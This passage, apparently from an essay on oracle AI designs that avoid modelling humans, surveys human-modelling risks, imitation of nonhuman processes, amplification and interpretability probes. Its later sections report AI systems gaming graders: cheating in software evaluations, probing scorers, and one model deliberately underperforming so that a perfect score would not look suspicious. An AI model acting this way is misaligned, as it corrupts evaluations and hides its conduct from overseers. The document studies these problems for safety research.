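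They also worry that if a system accurately represents what people value and tries to protect it, a third party could extract concessions from the system by threatening those things. This applies more to an autonomous agent than to an oracle, which can concede only its answers.

Another concern is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to feel pain or pleasure. Bostrom calls mistreating such simulated beings "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that systems that model humans are more likely to create these beings than systems that do not. The risk presumably depends on the level of detail, since an oracle can predict that an engineer dislikes slender piers without simulating her mind.

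Finally, a system that predicts people could develop parts that behave like agents with goals. People choose actions for their consequences, and one way to predict such a planner is to search through many possible planners for one that behaves the same way. The planner it finds might have aims the developers never intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk, but only slightly. They present none of their arguments as decisive.

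### What overseers can tell apart

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant worried that the design of a system that models people is close to the design of one that manipulates them. By 2021 Garrabrant still thought that a system might slip from modelling into manipulation, but he was more concerned that overseers examining its internal workings would be unable to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them. He explained this in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

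He thought researchers might learn to distinguish a very capable system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, with perhaps twenty years of work. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate its overseers from one using its knowledge of people legitimately. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative thoughts. He said the 2019 post had left out this argument, which he now considered the strongest reason to avoid human models.

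An oracle that explains metal fatigue to an engineer and one that distracts her from a bad weld both predict what she believes and choose words to change her beliefs. An overseer who could see only that an oracle was predicting the engineer's beliefs would have to stop both or allow both.

Even the simpler rule requires a test that nobody has built. Garrabrant suggested looking for something like mutual information between the system and humans, but said he did not mean that measure literally. A participant proposed counting only the information that remains once physics and other background facts are known. Garrabrant thought the right concept might not exist yet. He compared the task to checking whether a credit-scoring system uses race by testing whether another program can infer applicants' race from the system's final layer of calculations. In that example, developers also train the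 system to pass the test. MacDermott's argument suggests this would be risky, because the system might learn to pass while still using race.

It is also unclear whether a rule against modelling humans should cover reasoning about agents in general. Another participant pointed out that a system limited to such reasoning might still attack whoever was running it, without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found this kind of reasoning "already scary, but not as scary", and Shah agreed that a strict rule should probably exclude it.

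The Alignment Research Center has explored a way to tell good behaviour from bad that doesn't require preventing the system from modelling people. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests that an AI like the SmartVault's would use different mechanisms to predict a video of the real diamond and a video of a convincing fake, and that training might be able to use this difference. It is less clear whether this would work for the two bridge oracles, because helpful explanation and manipulation may use the same mechanism for predicting the reader.

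Shah agreed that a system would be harder to check if its legitimate work was close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that overseers could do it. They could search for situations in which the system behaves badly and train it not to, examine the concepts it has learned for signs of deception, and ask what it would have done in other circumstances. He expected a system under human oversight to learn some things about people, but thought the oversight could still stop it from manipulating them. With many caveats, he also thought training would usually produce the behaviour its developers intended.

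Neither of them offered measurements, and they disagree mainly about how good the tools for inspecting AI systems will become. The failed probe in Wen and colleagues' study gives Garrabrant uncertain support, because it examined a model from the experiments that Chandna and colleagues dispute. Garrabrant thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk, and he did not claim to know that avoiding human models was safer. He thought researchers should work on both because he was not satisfied with either.

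## Answering questions by imitating a process with no human in it

Garrabrant hoped that overseers could one day forbid a system to think about people at all. Such a ban would be easier to enforce if thinking about people never raised the system's score. Developers could try to arrange this by training the oracle without a judge to reproduce the results of a nonhuman process, such as a program or a physical measurement.

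### What the score rewards

The target process is the procedure whose outputs the oracle learns to reproduce. Call it P, so that P(q) is its answer to a question q. The developers choose a set of training questions, D, and record P(q) for each one. If f(q) is the oracle's answer, training tries to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(f) = the average, over all q in D, of d(f(q), P(q))

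Here d is the distance between two answers. For yes-or-no questions, d could be 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. For temperature forecasts, it could be the difference in degrees. The loss can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the oracle gives P's answer to every question in D.

Suppose P is an engineer who says whether bridge designs are sound. The loss is lowest when the oracle says what she would say, including her mistakes and her distrust of slender piers. But if P is a physics simulation that adds weight to a virtual bridge until it breaks, the loss is lowest when the oracle gives the simulation's result. The engineer isn't in the loss formula, so an oracle that already matches the simulation can't lower its loss by predicting her.

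The design fully determines the simulation's verdict, so H(P(q) | q) = 0 and facts about people don't help to predict it. Facts about the engineer do help to predict her verdict, because it also depends on her training and how tired she is.

Removing the judge does not make the oracle honest, because this loss rewards it for reporting what P would output, even when the oracle has learned that P is wrong. If the simulation ignores wind, and the oracle has learned that wind would bring a bridge down, it still scores better by calling the bridge sound. The oracle is therefore rewarded for copying the simulation's mistakes, just as it would be for copying a human judge's. The difference is that learning that a simulation ignores wind does little to help the oracle flatter or mislead an engineer.

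A program also does not count as free of humans if it reproduces someone's judgements, as a model trained to predict the engineer's ratings would.

People also choose P and D, and their choices can affect the score when the oracle has to guess. A student who can't solve an exam problem may assume it has a neat solution, because otherwise the examiner wouldn't have set it. Similarly, if engineers submit only designs they doubt, an oracle that has learned this can guess "unsound" and often be right. Developers can remove this advantage by generating the designs at random. Even then, some information about people may reach the oracle, because the things people make reveal how they think, as *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* observes.

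### Searches, proofs, games and measurements

The simplest process for the oracle to imitate is a brute-force search, which tries every possible answer and keeps the best. For example, a program can find the shortest route for a lorry through ten towns by comparing all 3,628,800 orders of visiting them. The oracle could also imitate a long simulation, which follows one system step by step and also needs a lot of computing power. In both cases, the oracle is useful if it learns to give the same answer much faster.

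A proof checker evaluates answers rather than producing them, so its most natural use is to grade an oracle by how many of its proofs pass. Developers can also use it to build a process for the oracle to imitate, which generates every string of symbols, shortest first, until the checker accepts one. With 50 symbols there are nearly 10¹⁷ strings of length ten, so this would be far too slow for any interesting theorem. In both uses, the checker rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it is.

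In self-play, a system learns a game by playing against itself, and the rules determine who wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way. The target changes during training because each version learns from games against a stronger opponent. The system also has to predict that opponent, so a process with no human in it can still teach a system about agents. The strict rule against all reasoning about agents, which Shah thought sensible, would exclude some self-play.

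For some questions, laboratory measurements give the most reliable answers. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that scientists had measured. Shah cited it as an example of superhuman scientific work that does not depend on learning from humans. Measurements contain random errors, but if d is the squared difference between the oracle's answer and the measurement, the oracle does best by predicting the average of many repeated measurements, which again requires no knowledge of its readers.

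This works for proteins because a protein keeps its shape whatever anyone predicts. It is less safe for forecasts that people act on, like the one about lorries crossing the bridge. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that, in such cases, an ordinary question-answering system has both an incentive and the ability to influence the world.

These examples share a feature that came up in the question session after the conversation that Bensinger published. Someone asked how to build a system that does not model humans, given that developers usually train on huge collections of data such as all the videos on YouTube. Garrabrant replied that a system for playing Go need not model humans, and that methods close to self-play might also work for physics. Shah added that this would require a simulated environment. Donald Hobson then remarked that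 anything these methods can do in practice is easy to do by brute force with unlimited computing power. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, is a clever way of playing Go on real computers, but an unlimited computer could examine every possible game.

Hobson's remark suggests a way to tell which questions suit this kind of oracle. Developers can ask whether they could write a program that would find the answer, however long it took. They could write one for the lorry's route, but a program to find which of two parks the residents would enjoy more would have to simulate the residents.

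Garrabrant imagined scientists using a system that had become very good at tasks people could in principle solve by brute force. Hobson suggested a general solver for differential equations, which describe how things change. Garrabrant did not know how to get from such a system to something like reliable brain-scanning technology. He thought it might be possible to turn the problem of building a quantum computer into mathematical questions, but called specifying such problems "super hard".

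Training also requires actual answers from P, so an answer that takes a million years to compute can't serve as a label. Developers can use a faster program that gives approximate answers, train on questions small enough to solve exactly, or build answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones.

### Imitating a chess program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through possible continuations of a game. Each question was a chess position together with a legal move. P(q) was Stockfish's estimate, after 50 milliseconds of calculation, of the chance of winning with that move. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates for positions from ten million games on the website Lichess, which would have taken about 24 years if made one after another.

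The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 bands, and the network assigned a probability to each. They trained it on Stockfish's estimates, without anyone rating the moves. Its loss was roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the band containing Stockfish's estimate, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a quarter gives two bits. The network also got some credit for probability it gave to neighbouring bands.

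The largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers. It estimated the value of each legal move and played the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so it can't have done this by memorising them.

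However, Stockfish with the same 50-millisecond limit solved 99.8% of the puzzles. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish was rated 2711 and the network 2299. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

They contrast their network, which was trained on the chess engine Stockfish, with Maia, a system trained on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players at different levels. If most players of a certain strength would miss a particular checkmate, Maia scores best by predicting that they will miss it, while the network trained on Stockfish scores best by recognising that the checkmate wins. Both learn from positions that arose in human games, but only Maia has to learn the mistakes people make.

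People still influenced Stockfish and the training data. Humans played the ten million games, so the positions reflect how humans play. Stockfish evaluates positions with a network trained on the estimates of an earlier version, which relied on human rules of thumb. The imitating network could learn something about chess players from these influences, but the score does not reward it for predicting what a spectator would think of its moves.

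The experiment also shows how people's choice of labels can cause mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced win as a 100% chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves and one in five received the same label. Their network also had no memory of its earlier moves. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans instead of finishing the game, and could end up drawing or even losing. Copying the labels perfectly would not have prevented this. To work around the problem, they let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best options all looked almost certain to win.

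Imitating a program also tends to limit the oracle to that program's ability. Ruoss and colleagues mention this as a safety advantage, because a system unlikely to do much better than its target is also unlikely to gain surprising new abilities. Self-play does not have the same limit. A network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source self-play project, had a tournament rating of 2418 without search, compared with 2299 for the network that imitated Stockfish. The comparison is rough because the two systems received different information about each game.

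### Folding a chain on a grid

If developers want exact answers, they can start with small versions of a problem, such as finding the lowest-energy fold of a simplified protein. The protein is a chain of beads on a square grid. Each bead sits on a grid point next to the previous bead, and no two beads share a point. Some beads are sticky. The energy of a fold goes down by one for each pair of sticky beads that are next to each other on the grid but not consecutive in the chain.

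Suppose a chain has four beads, and only the two end beads are sticky. Laying it out takes three steps, with four choices for the first and three for each of the others, so there are 36 possible paths. The ends touch only when the chain forms a U, which happens in eight of them. The lowest energy is therefore −1.

The target process P can solve longer chains in the same way, by trying every path that does not cross itself. The table shows how long this would take a program that checks a million folds per second.

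| Steps in the chain | Possible folds | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | almost none |
| 10 | 44,100 | 0.04 seconds |
| 20 | 897,697,164 | 15 minutes |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | over 150 million years |

To make training questions, the developers toss a coin for each bead to decide whether it is sticky. A chain of 10 steps has 11 beads, so there are 2,048 possible chains, and the program can solve all of them in about 90 seconds. A chain of 20 steps has 21 beads, so there are over two million possible chains. Solving all of them would take about 60 years, but solving a random sample of 1,000 would take about ten days.

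The developers also have to choose d carefully, because several folds can be equally good. For example, turning a fold on its side does not change its energy. They could define d as the difference between the energy of the oracle's fold and the lowest possible energy. If the oracle finds a best fold for 990 out of 1,000 chains and misses by one contact on the other ten, its loss is 0.01. If it proposes an impossible fold, with two beads on the same point, the program can give it a large penalty.

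If a biochemist scored drawings of the folds instead, the oracle would do best by learning her preferences, such as favouring neat folds over untidy ones with lower energy. The exhaustive search involves no such preferences, and because the chains are chosen by coin toss, the choice reveals nothing about the people asking.

After training on short chains, the oracle receives a chain of 51 beads and proposes a fold with an energy of −12. Anyone can check this by tracing the path and counting the contacts. The check proves that the lowest possible energy is −12 or less, but it doesn't rule out a fold at −13. Doing so by brute force would take more than 150 million years.

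Sometimes a mathematical argument can settle whether the oracle's fold is optimal. If the grid points are coloured black and white like a chessboard, neighbouring points always have different colours. The beads therefore alternate in colour along the chain, and every contact joins an odd-numbered bead to an even-numbered one. A bead in the middle of the chain has four neighbouring points, and the chain itself occupies two of them, which leaves room for at most two contacts. If the chain has six sticky odd-numbered beads, none of them at the ends, it can have at most 12 contacts, and the oracle's fold must be one of the best. With seven such beads the limit could be as high as 14, and the oracle's fold might or might not be optimal.

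The oracle may well do worse on long chains, because it could have learned shortcuts that work only on short ones. But training never rewarded it for making a mediocre fold look good to a person, so there is less reason to expect people to overlook its mistakes. Unlike the engineers who had to approve a transit plan, the developers can also measure the energy of a fold without relying on anyone's impression of it, although they usually can't tell how much better another fold might be.

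### Splitting a hard question into easier ones

Developers can also use an oracle's answers to easier questions to train it on questions that are too hard to answer directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this iterated amplification. They intended it mainly for problems too complicated for a person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system.

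A person, H, receives the question and can consult several copies of the current system, X. She might ask one copy which design serves passengers better, another which costs less, and a third what could go wrong. She then combines their replies into an answer, and the developers train X to give that answer by itself. This makes X slightly better, so H and several copies of the improved X can then answer slightly harder questions.

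To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a model, H′, to predict which smaller questions she would ask and how she would combine the replies. H′ then takes her place in producing most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a similar method, imitative amplification, and notes that an actual human doesn't have to take part every time. However, replacing a person with a prediction of what she would do still leaves her in the target process, and it means that the developers have deliberately built a human model.

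The experiments of Christiano and colleagues did remove the person. They used five mathematical tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network, and wrote a program for each task that split the questions. One task starts with a rule, σ, that sends each of 64 items to a place in the list. The question is where an item x ends up after the rule has been applied many times, for example 13. The program splits this into two questions about applying the rule six times, then looks up one further step:

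σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

At first X answers at random. The program can still work out the result of two or three applications by looking up each step, so X learns these answers first. The program can then use X's answers to work out four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. This process never requires a list of correct answers to the harder questions.

X learned all five tasks. At worst, it learned somewhat more slowly than a system trained directly on the correct answers, and it used about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, whereas the system trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. If a person had done the splitting, the work would have been tedious but possible, unlike providing tens of millions of examples.

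The program can split the chain-of-beads problem in a similar way. The question becomes "Given the beads placed so far, what is the lowest energy this chain can reach?" The program asks the oracle the same question for each free point where the next bead could go (at most three after the first step) and takes the lowest reply. Once every bead is in place, it counts the contacts. A training answer for a long chain then needs a few replies from the oracle instead of a search through 5 × 10²¹ folds.

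Unlike the exhaustive search, this process can pass on the oracle's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting, because a correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. If each level added a 1% chance of error, an answer that depended on 50 levels would be right about 60% of the time. The developers could catch some of these errors by following the oracle's choices to a complete fold and comparing that fold's energy with the prediction, but they would not notice if the oracle had overlooked a better fold.

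### What changes when a program does the splitting

A person who splits questions passes on her value judgements as well as her method. To compare the transit designs, she must decide how to weigh a cheaper system against a more convenient one. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn such judgements, because there is no outside measure of a good transit system. If a program replaces her, the only value judgements X can learn from the training answers are those the programmers wrote into the rules. However, a program can replace her only if someone can write those rules. The five tasks show that the training method works, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks provide no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

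A person may also have goals other than answering the question. In the session with Garrabrant and Shah, another participant, Joe Collman, imagined a kind person with access to a very capable team of copies of herself. Someone asks her whether she likes bananas, and she decides to explain how to save lives instead. A system trained on her answers would learn to do the same. Shah replied that developers should choose people who try to do what the user wants, but Collman suspected that almost anyone would decide as she did after enough reflection. A splitting program avoids this problem because it has no wider concerns that could lead it to ignore the question.

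Garrabrant hoped that amplification with people could come close to having no human in the process. He suggested that people might have access to a general reasoning skill that is not specific to humans but nobody can write as code. They could supply this skill by following strict procedures. He thought amplification, properly done, should work almost as well if "well-intentioned aliens" replaced the people.

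Hobson was doubtful. He contrasted amplification that started from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with amplification trained on people, which he thought would obviously contain a "core of humanity". He argued that even people only solving equations would give away other information, such as a human habit of always trying whole numbers first. Garrabrant accepted that this could happen, but thought a system might achieve something valuable before it caused trouble. Hobson also objected that the aliens would not understand English. Garrabrant replied that facts about people could reach the system separately while the aliens did the splitting, but said he might be wrong.

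Shah at first thought that a system's knowledge of people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who provides the feedback. In terms of the loss, he thought D mattered more than P. Garrabrant persuaded him that what the feedback covers also matters. Outcome feedback scores only the result, such as whether a solar panel design works, while process feedback also scores how the system reached the result. Since nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of humans, process feedback carries a lot of information about the people who give it.

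Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but add only about 1% in a sales or marketing system, which would have to learn about people anyway. He said developers could avoid process feedback by replacing the person with an automated score for results, but thought this would lose most of the point of amplification. Garrabrant agreed that the researchers who favour such methods would not be excited by a version without process feedback.

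Using human judgement only rarely is also not enough to avoid modelling humans. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a procedure in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a verifier checks a small part of their reasoning. If a step depends on human judgement, the verifier asks real people about it, but the two systems predict what people would say. This can keep the number of human judgements small even when the reasoning is very long. But the systems are trained to win the argument, so they benefit from accurately predicting the people who may be asked.

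### Imitating humans on purpose

Some researchers recommend using a human as the target process. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training would push it away from such behaviour.

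A system that imitates people needs a model of them, since predicting people is its whole task. But unlike a system trained on approval, an imitator of an engineer scores well by writing the report she would have written, whether or not anyone likes it. If she never misleads her clients, a good imitation of her won't either. However, people sometimes mislead each other, and an imitator will learn this too if it is in the data. Bengio and colleagues warn that language models trained to predict text may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction and does not rule out ordinary human dishonesty.

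Most of their paper responds to arguments that an imitator could be dangerous despite being trained to copy harmless behaviour. One argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to, so a system might develop a part that makes these decisions in pursuit of accuracy. That part might conclude that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. This worry does not depend on the target being human, so it could also apply to an oracle that imitates a search program.

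Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. All its experience fits the simpler belief that its choices affect only the calculation of the next prediction. To believe otherwise, it would need an extra account of how its choices change the state of a particular computer on Earth. A critic might say that a system able to predict humans already understands the Earth, including its own computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of the Earth covers only what the system actually does, but choosing between actions requires predicting the effects of actions it never takes.

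This reply seems stronger for the oracle that folds chains, because that oracle can get a perfect score without modelling the Earth at all. An oracle that imitates humans needs a lot of information about the Earth, so it already has much of what it would need to identify itself as a computer there.

Cohen and Hutter attribute another argument to Christiano. A predictor that considers many possible explanations of its data might consider one in which intelligent beings elsewhere produce the data so that the predictor will simulate them, and plan to insert a false answer at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter respond that it would be simpler to suppose that the data come directly from the world those beings are copying. The worry is again smaller for the chain-folding oracle, because a few lines of code explain every answer it sees in training, while no explanation that short exists for human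 behaviour.

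## What such an oracle would need in practice

Folding beads on a grid is a convenient task for an oracle because a program can write the questions and check the answers. To build an oracle for real science, developers would need enough scored questions on harder problems, a grader that the oracle can't fool or alter, some control over the goals that training produces, a way to detect a model of humans inside the system, and a limit on how much people select among trained versions.

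### Enough questions, and reasons to trust the rest

When the target process is a program, producing labels takes computing time instead of people's time. Ruoss and colleagues could therefore use 15.3 billion of them. For games and mathematical puzzles, developers can have as many labels as they can pay for. Labels from a laboratory come much more slowly, because someone has to carry out each measurement.

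Developers also need questions for testing. Suppose they test the folding oracle on 3,000 new chains of 21 beads, which the exhaustive search can solve in about a month, and the oracle makes no mistakes. An oracle that was wrong on one chain in a thousand would have a 5% chance of doing this well (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

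This holds only for chains chosen in the same way as the test chains. It is little evidence about chains of 51 beads, or about real proteins, whose sequences were not chosen by coin tosses. Højmark and colleagues describe two systems that seemed competent until conditions changed. One was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. The other was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital each X-ray came from.

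Developers can look for such shortcuts by training the oracle on chains of up to 15 steps and testing it on chains of 16 to 20, which the exhaustive search can still solve. If the oracle stays accurate, they have some reason to trust it on slightly longer chains. But a shortcut could work up to 25 steps and then fail. The safest policy is to use the oracle only where someone can check each answer, as with a formal proof. This excludes many of the questions that people would most like an oracle to answer.

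### A grader that the oracle cannot fool or alter

Replacing the judge with a program removes the reward for predicting a person, but the oracle can then raise its score by predicting the program. Suppose the folding grader rewards contacts between sticky beads, and the programmer forgot to add a check that no two beads share a grid point. In a chain of 51 sticky beads, a legal fold has at most 50 contacts, because each of the 25 even-numbered beads has room for two. An illegal fold could put all 26 odd-numbered beads on one point and all 25 even-numbered beads on a neighbouring point. The faulty grader would count 26 × 25 = 650 neighbouring pairs, subtract the 50 that are consecutive in the chain, and give credit for 600 contacts.

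An oracle could learn this trick without modelling humans. The developers would notice a score of 600, but they might miss a fault that added one contact to a few unusual folds.

Graders for more realistic tasks give a model more opportunities to cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

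METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and notes that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the findings before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

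The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, but the estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how people classified the cheating. If nobody had been looking for cheating, the grader would have recorded it as success and, in training, rewarded the model for it.

Some models go further and try to find out how their grader works. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), from a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that when AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on an outside company, they most often did so to learn how the scorer worked.

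Højmark and colleagues found similar behaviour in versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one transcript, which they chose as a striking example, the model added irrelevant code to its solution because a hidden file called grader.py checked for it. On tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. The models mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30% to 32%, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases. Training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised the average effect of its beliefs about the grader on its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

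Modelling the grader can also lead a system back to modelling people. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, in which a model accessed the correct answers without authorisation. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A program scored the solution, but the model also considered how a person might react to the score.

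An oracle has fewer ways to cheat than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could run code in its test environment. Developers can limit them further by running the grader on a separate computer, accepting only answers in a fixed format, and never executing an answer as code. A checker for formal proofs probably comes closest to a grader that can't be fooled, because its rules are exact and the program can be small. But it confirms only the theorem that somebody wrote down, and *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that people who specify a task explicitly usually leave out something they care about.

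### Control over the goals that training produces

A perfect grader would ensure that only correct answers score well, but it would not determine why the oracle gives them. Training may produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this problem, called inner alignment, among those that remain for a trained oracle.

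For example, one system might give low-energy folds because it has learned to compute them, while another gives them to keep its score high. Both get the same score, so training cannot favour the system the developers want. Adding more varied questions often exposes a system that has learned the wrong goal. But Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a system that pursues the score itself, because it will try to score well on the new questions too.

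*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also distinguishes a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores any effect its answers might have on the world, from one that takes these effects into account. The second kind could improve its predictions by making the world more predictable, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. Training on chains of beads can't distinguish between the two, because proposing a fold never changes the lowest energy a chain can reach. The difference might appear only when someone asked for a forecast.

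Avoiding human guidance could make unintended goals harder to rule out. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant said that a system that doesn't learn reasoning from people might have to discover it through something like evolution. Training could search through a vast number of internal procedures and keep whichever produced good results. Natural selection produced brains in a similar way, without anyone specifying how they should work. Garrabrant expected the resulting procedure to be hard to understand because it would work "in an alien way". A larger search also has more chances to find a procedure that contains a part with its own goals.

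Shah described the same risk in terms of feedback. If developers score only results, he said, the process that produces them "could be wild". Garrabrant agreed and admitted that, put this way, the risk might obviously be larger than those of human models, but then said he didn't know.

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about how much of this search developers could avoid. Garrabrant thought developers could build in known principles of good decision-making, and he was not too worried that taking inspiration from people would leak information about them. He doubted that how humans actually decide is a much better guide than their ideas about how one should decide. Shah thought that learning from people would usually be much easier. In his view, each piece of good decision-making that developers supply shortens the search, and amplification with people supplies a great many of these pieces.

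For a narrow task, the search may not be a serious problem. Self-play has produced strong Go and chess programs without human guidance. But the risk grows as the task requires more general reasoning. Shah thought avoiding human models was the lower-risk approach for systems somewhat smarter than people, but he was "way more scared" of it for far smarter systems. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he wouldn't want to rely on avoiding human models forever.

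No current method lets developers choose a system's goals reliably. Højmark and colleagues' test with invented documents can at least measure one kind of unintended goal, but only in a model that learns from text. An oracle that has seen only chains of beads couldn't learn anything from a document about its grader.

### Detecting a human model

If developers can't choose what an oracle learns, they could try to find out whether it has learned about people. The usual tool is a probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to make one that detects whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The probe is the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of text. The method produced 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers of the model.

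Some published probes of how language models represent their users look very accurate. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a language model from Meta. Their "reading probes", applied after a prompt had asked the model about the user, were wrong 2% to 6% of the time. The error rate was 4% to 9% for their "control probes", which were applied at the end of the user's message.

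However, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a program that never looked inside the model could do about as well. The program used only the words and short strings of letters in the conversations, which two language models had written while playing different kinds of users. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| User's attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
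|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

For gender, wording alone gives 92% accuracy and the reading probe gives 94%. For education, both probes do worse than wording alone. Llama may still model its users, but the accuracy of these probes is not good evidence that it does, because someone with only the transcripts could make nearly the same guesses. Chen and colleagues also used the control probes to change the model's replies, which is separate evidence that Garg's comparison doesn't address.

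Garg's comparison can also support the claim that a model represents something. Othello-GPT is a network trained on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which captured discs change colour. A program that tracks where players put discs but ignores captures correctly describes about 81% of squares. A probe of the network gets about 98% right, which closes 92% of the gap between that program and a perfect score. The network therefore seems to track captures.

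An oracle's developers would care most about whether it represents the people who score it. The nearest research concerns whether language models represent that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probes ranked the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models didn't always mention the distinction in their answers, so a system's silence about testing is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

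*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that these probes can respond to a prompt's layout, since tests often have a standard one, and so give developers false confidence. That result comes from a single model with eight billion parameters. The six-model comparison tried to avoid the problem by keeping style and content fixed and changing only the words that indicated a test or real use. But a program that looked only at the wording could detect those words too.

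Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which Zhu and colleagues gave two small language models stories about characters with false beliefs, such as someone who doesn't know that an object has moved. Using probes, they found patterns of activity that tracked the characters' beliefs. Altering these patterns changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. But the patterns for other people's beliefs shifted with small changes in wording that should not have mattered, so a probe could find a model of a human with one phrasing of a question and miss it with another.

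To certify an oracle, developers would have to show that no human model is present, which is harder than finding one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) considers an auditor who wants to certify that a model has no gender stereotypes. If her probe finds nothing, the information may be absent, or the probe may have failed to detect it. The result depends partly on how many examples she has and how many contain relevant evidence. If a human model would help an oracle answer only one question in a thousand, a probe trained on a thousand questions would have about one useful example.

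Tests on models with known secrets also suggest that looking inside a model is not always the best approach. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer as though its user were a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. They then gave a second model different kinds of evidence and asked it to guess the secret. Evidence from inside the first model helped, but the most effective methods used only text. In one, they began the first model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. The guesser knew that the secret was the user's gender, so it only had to choose between two answers. Developers inspecting an oracle would not know what to look for, and an oracle that produces only folds couldn't finish the sentence.

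Contestants for the Alignment Research Center's prize suggested recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to a system known to predict human behaviour. They could test, for example, how easily a small change would turn the simulator into such a predictor. The Center objects that training might produce a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but is too hard to adapt or decipher. It says none of these methods could handle such a simulator, but does not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

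### Limiting how much people select

Developers with a detector for human models would be tempted to use it repeatedly, discarding each version of the oracle that it flagged. MacDermott's arithmetic applies here too. If two in every hundred versions had no human model, and the detector were wrong 5% of the time, only 28% of the versions that passed would be free of human models.

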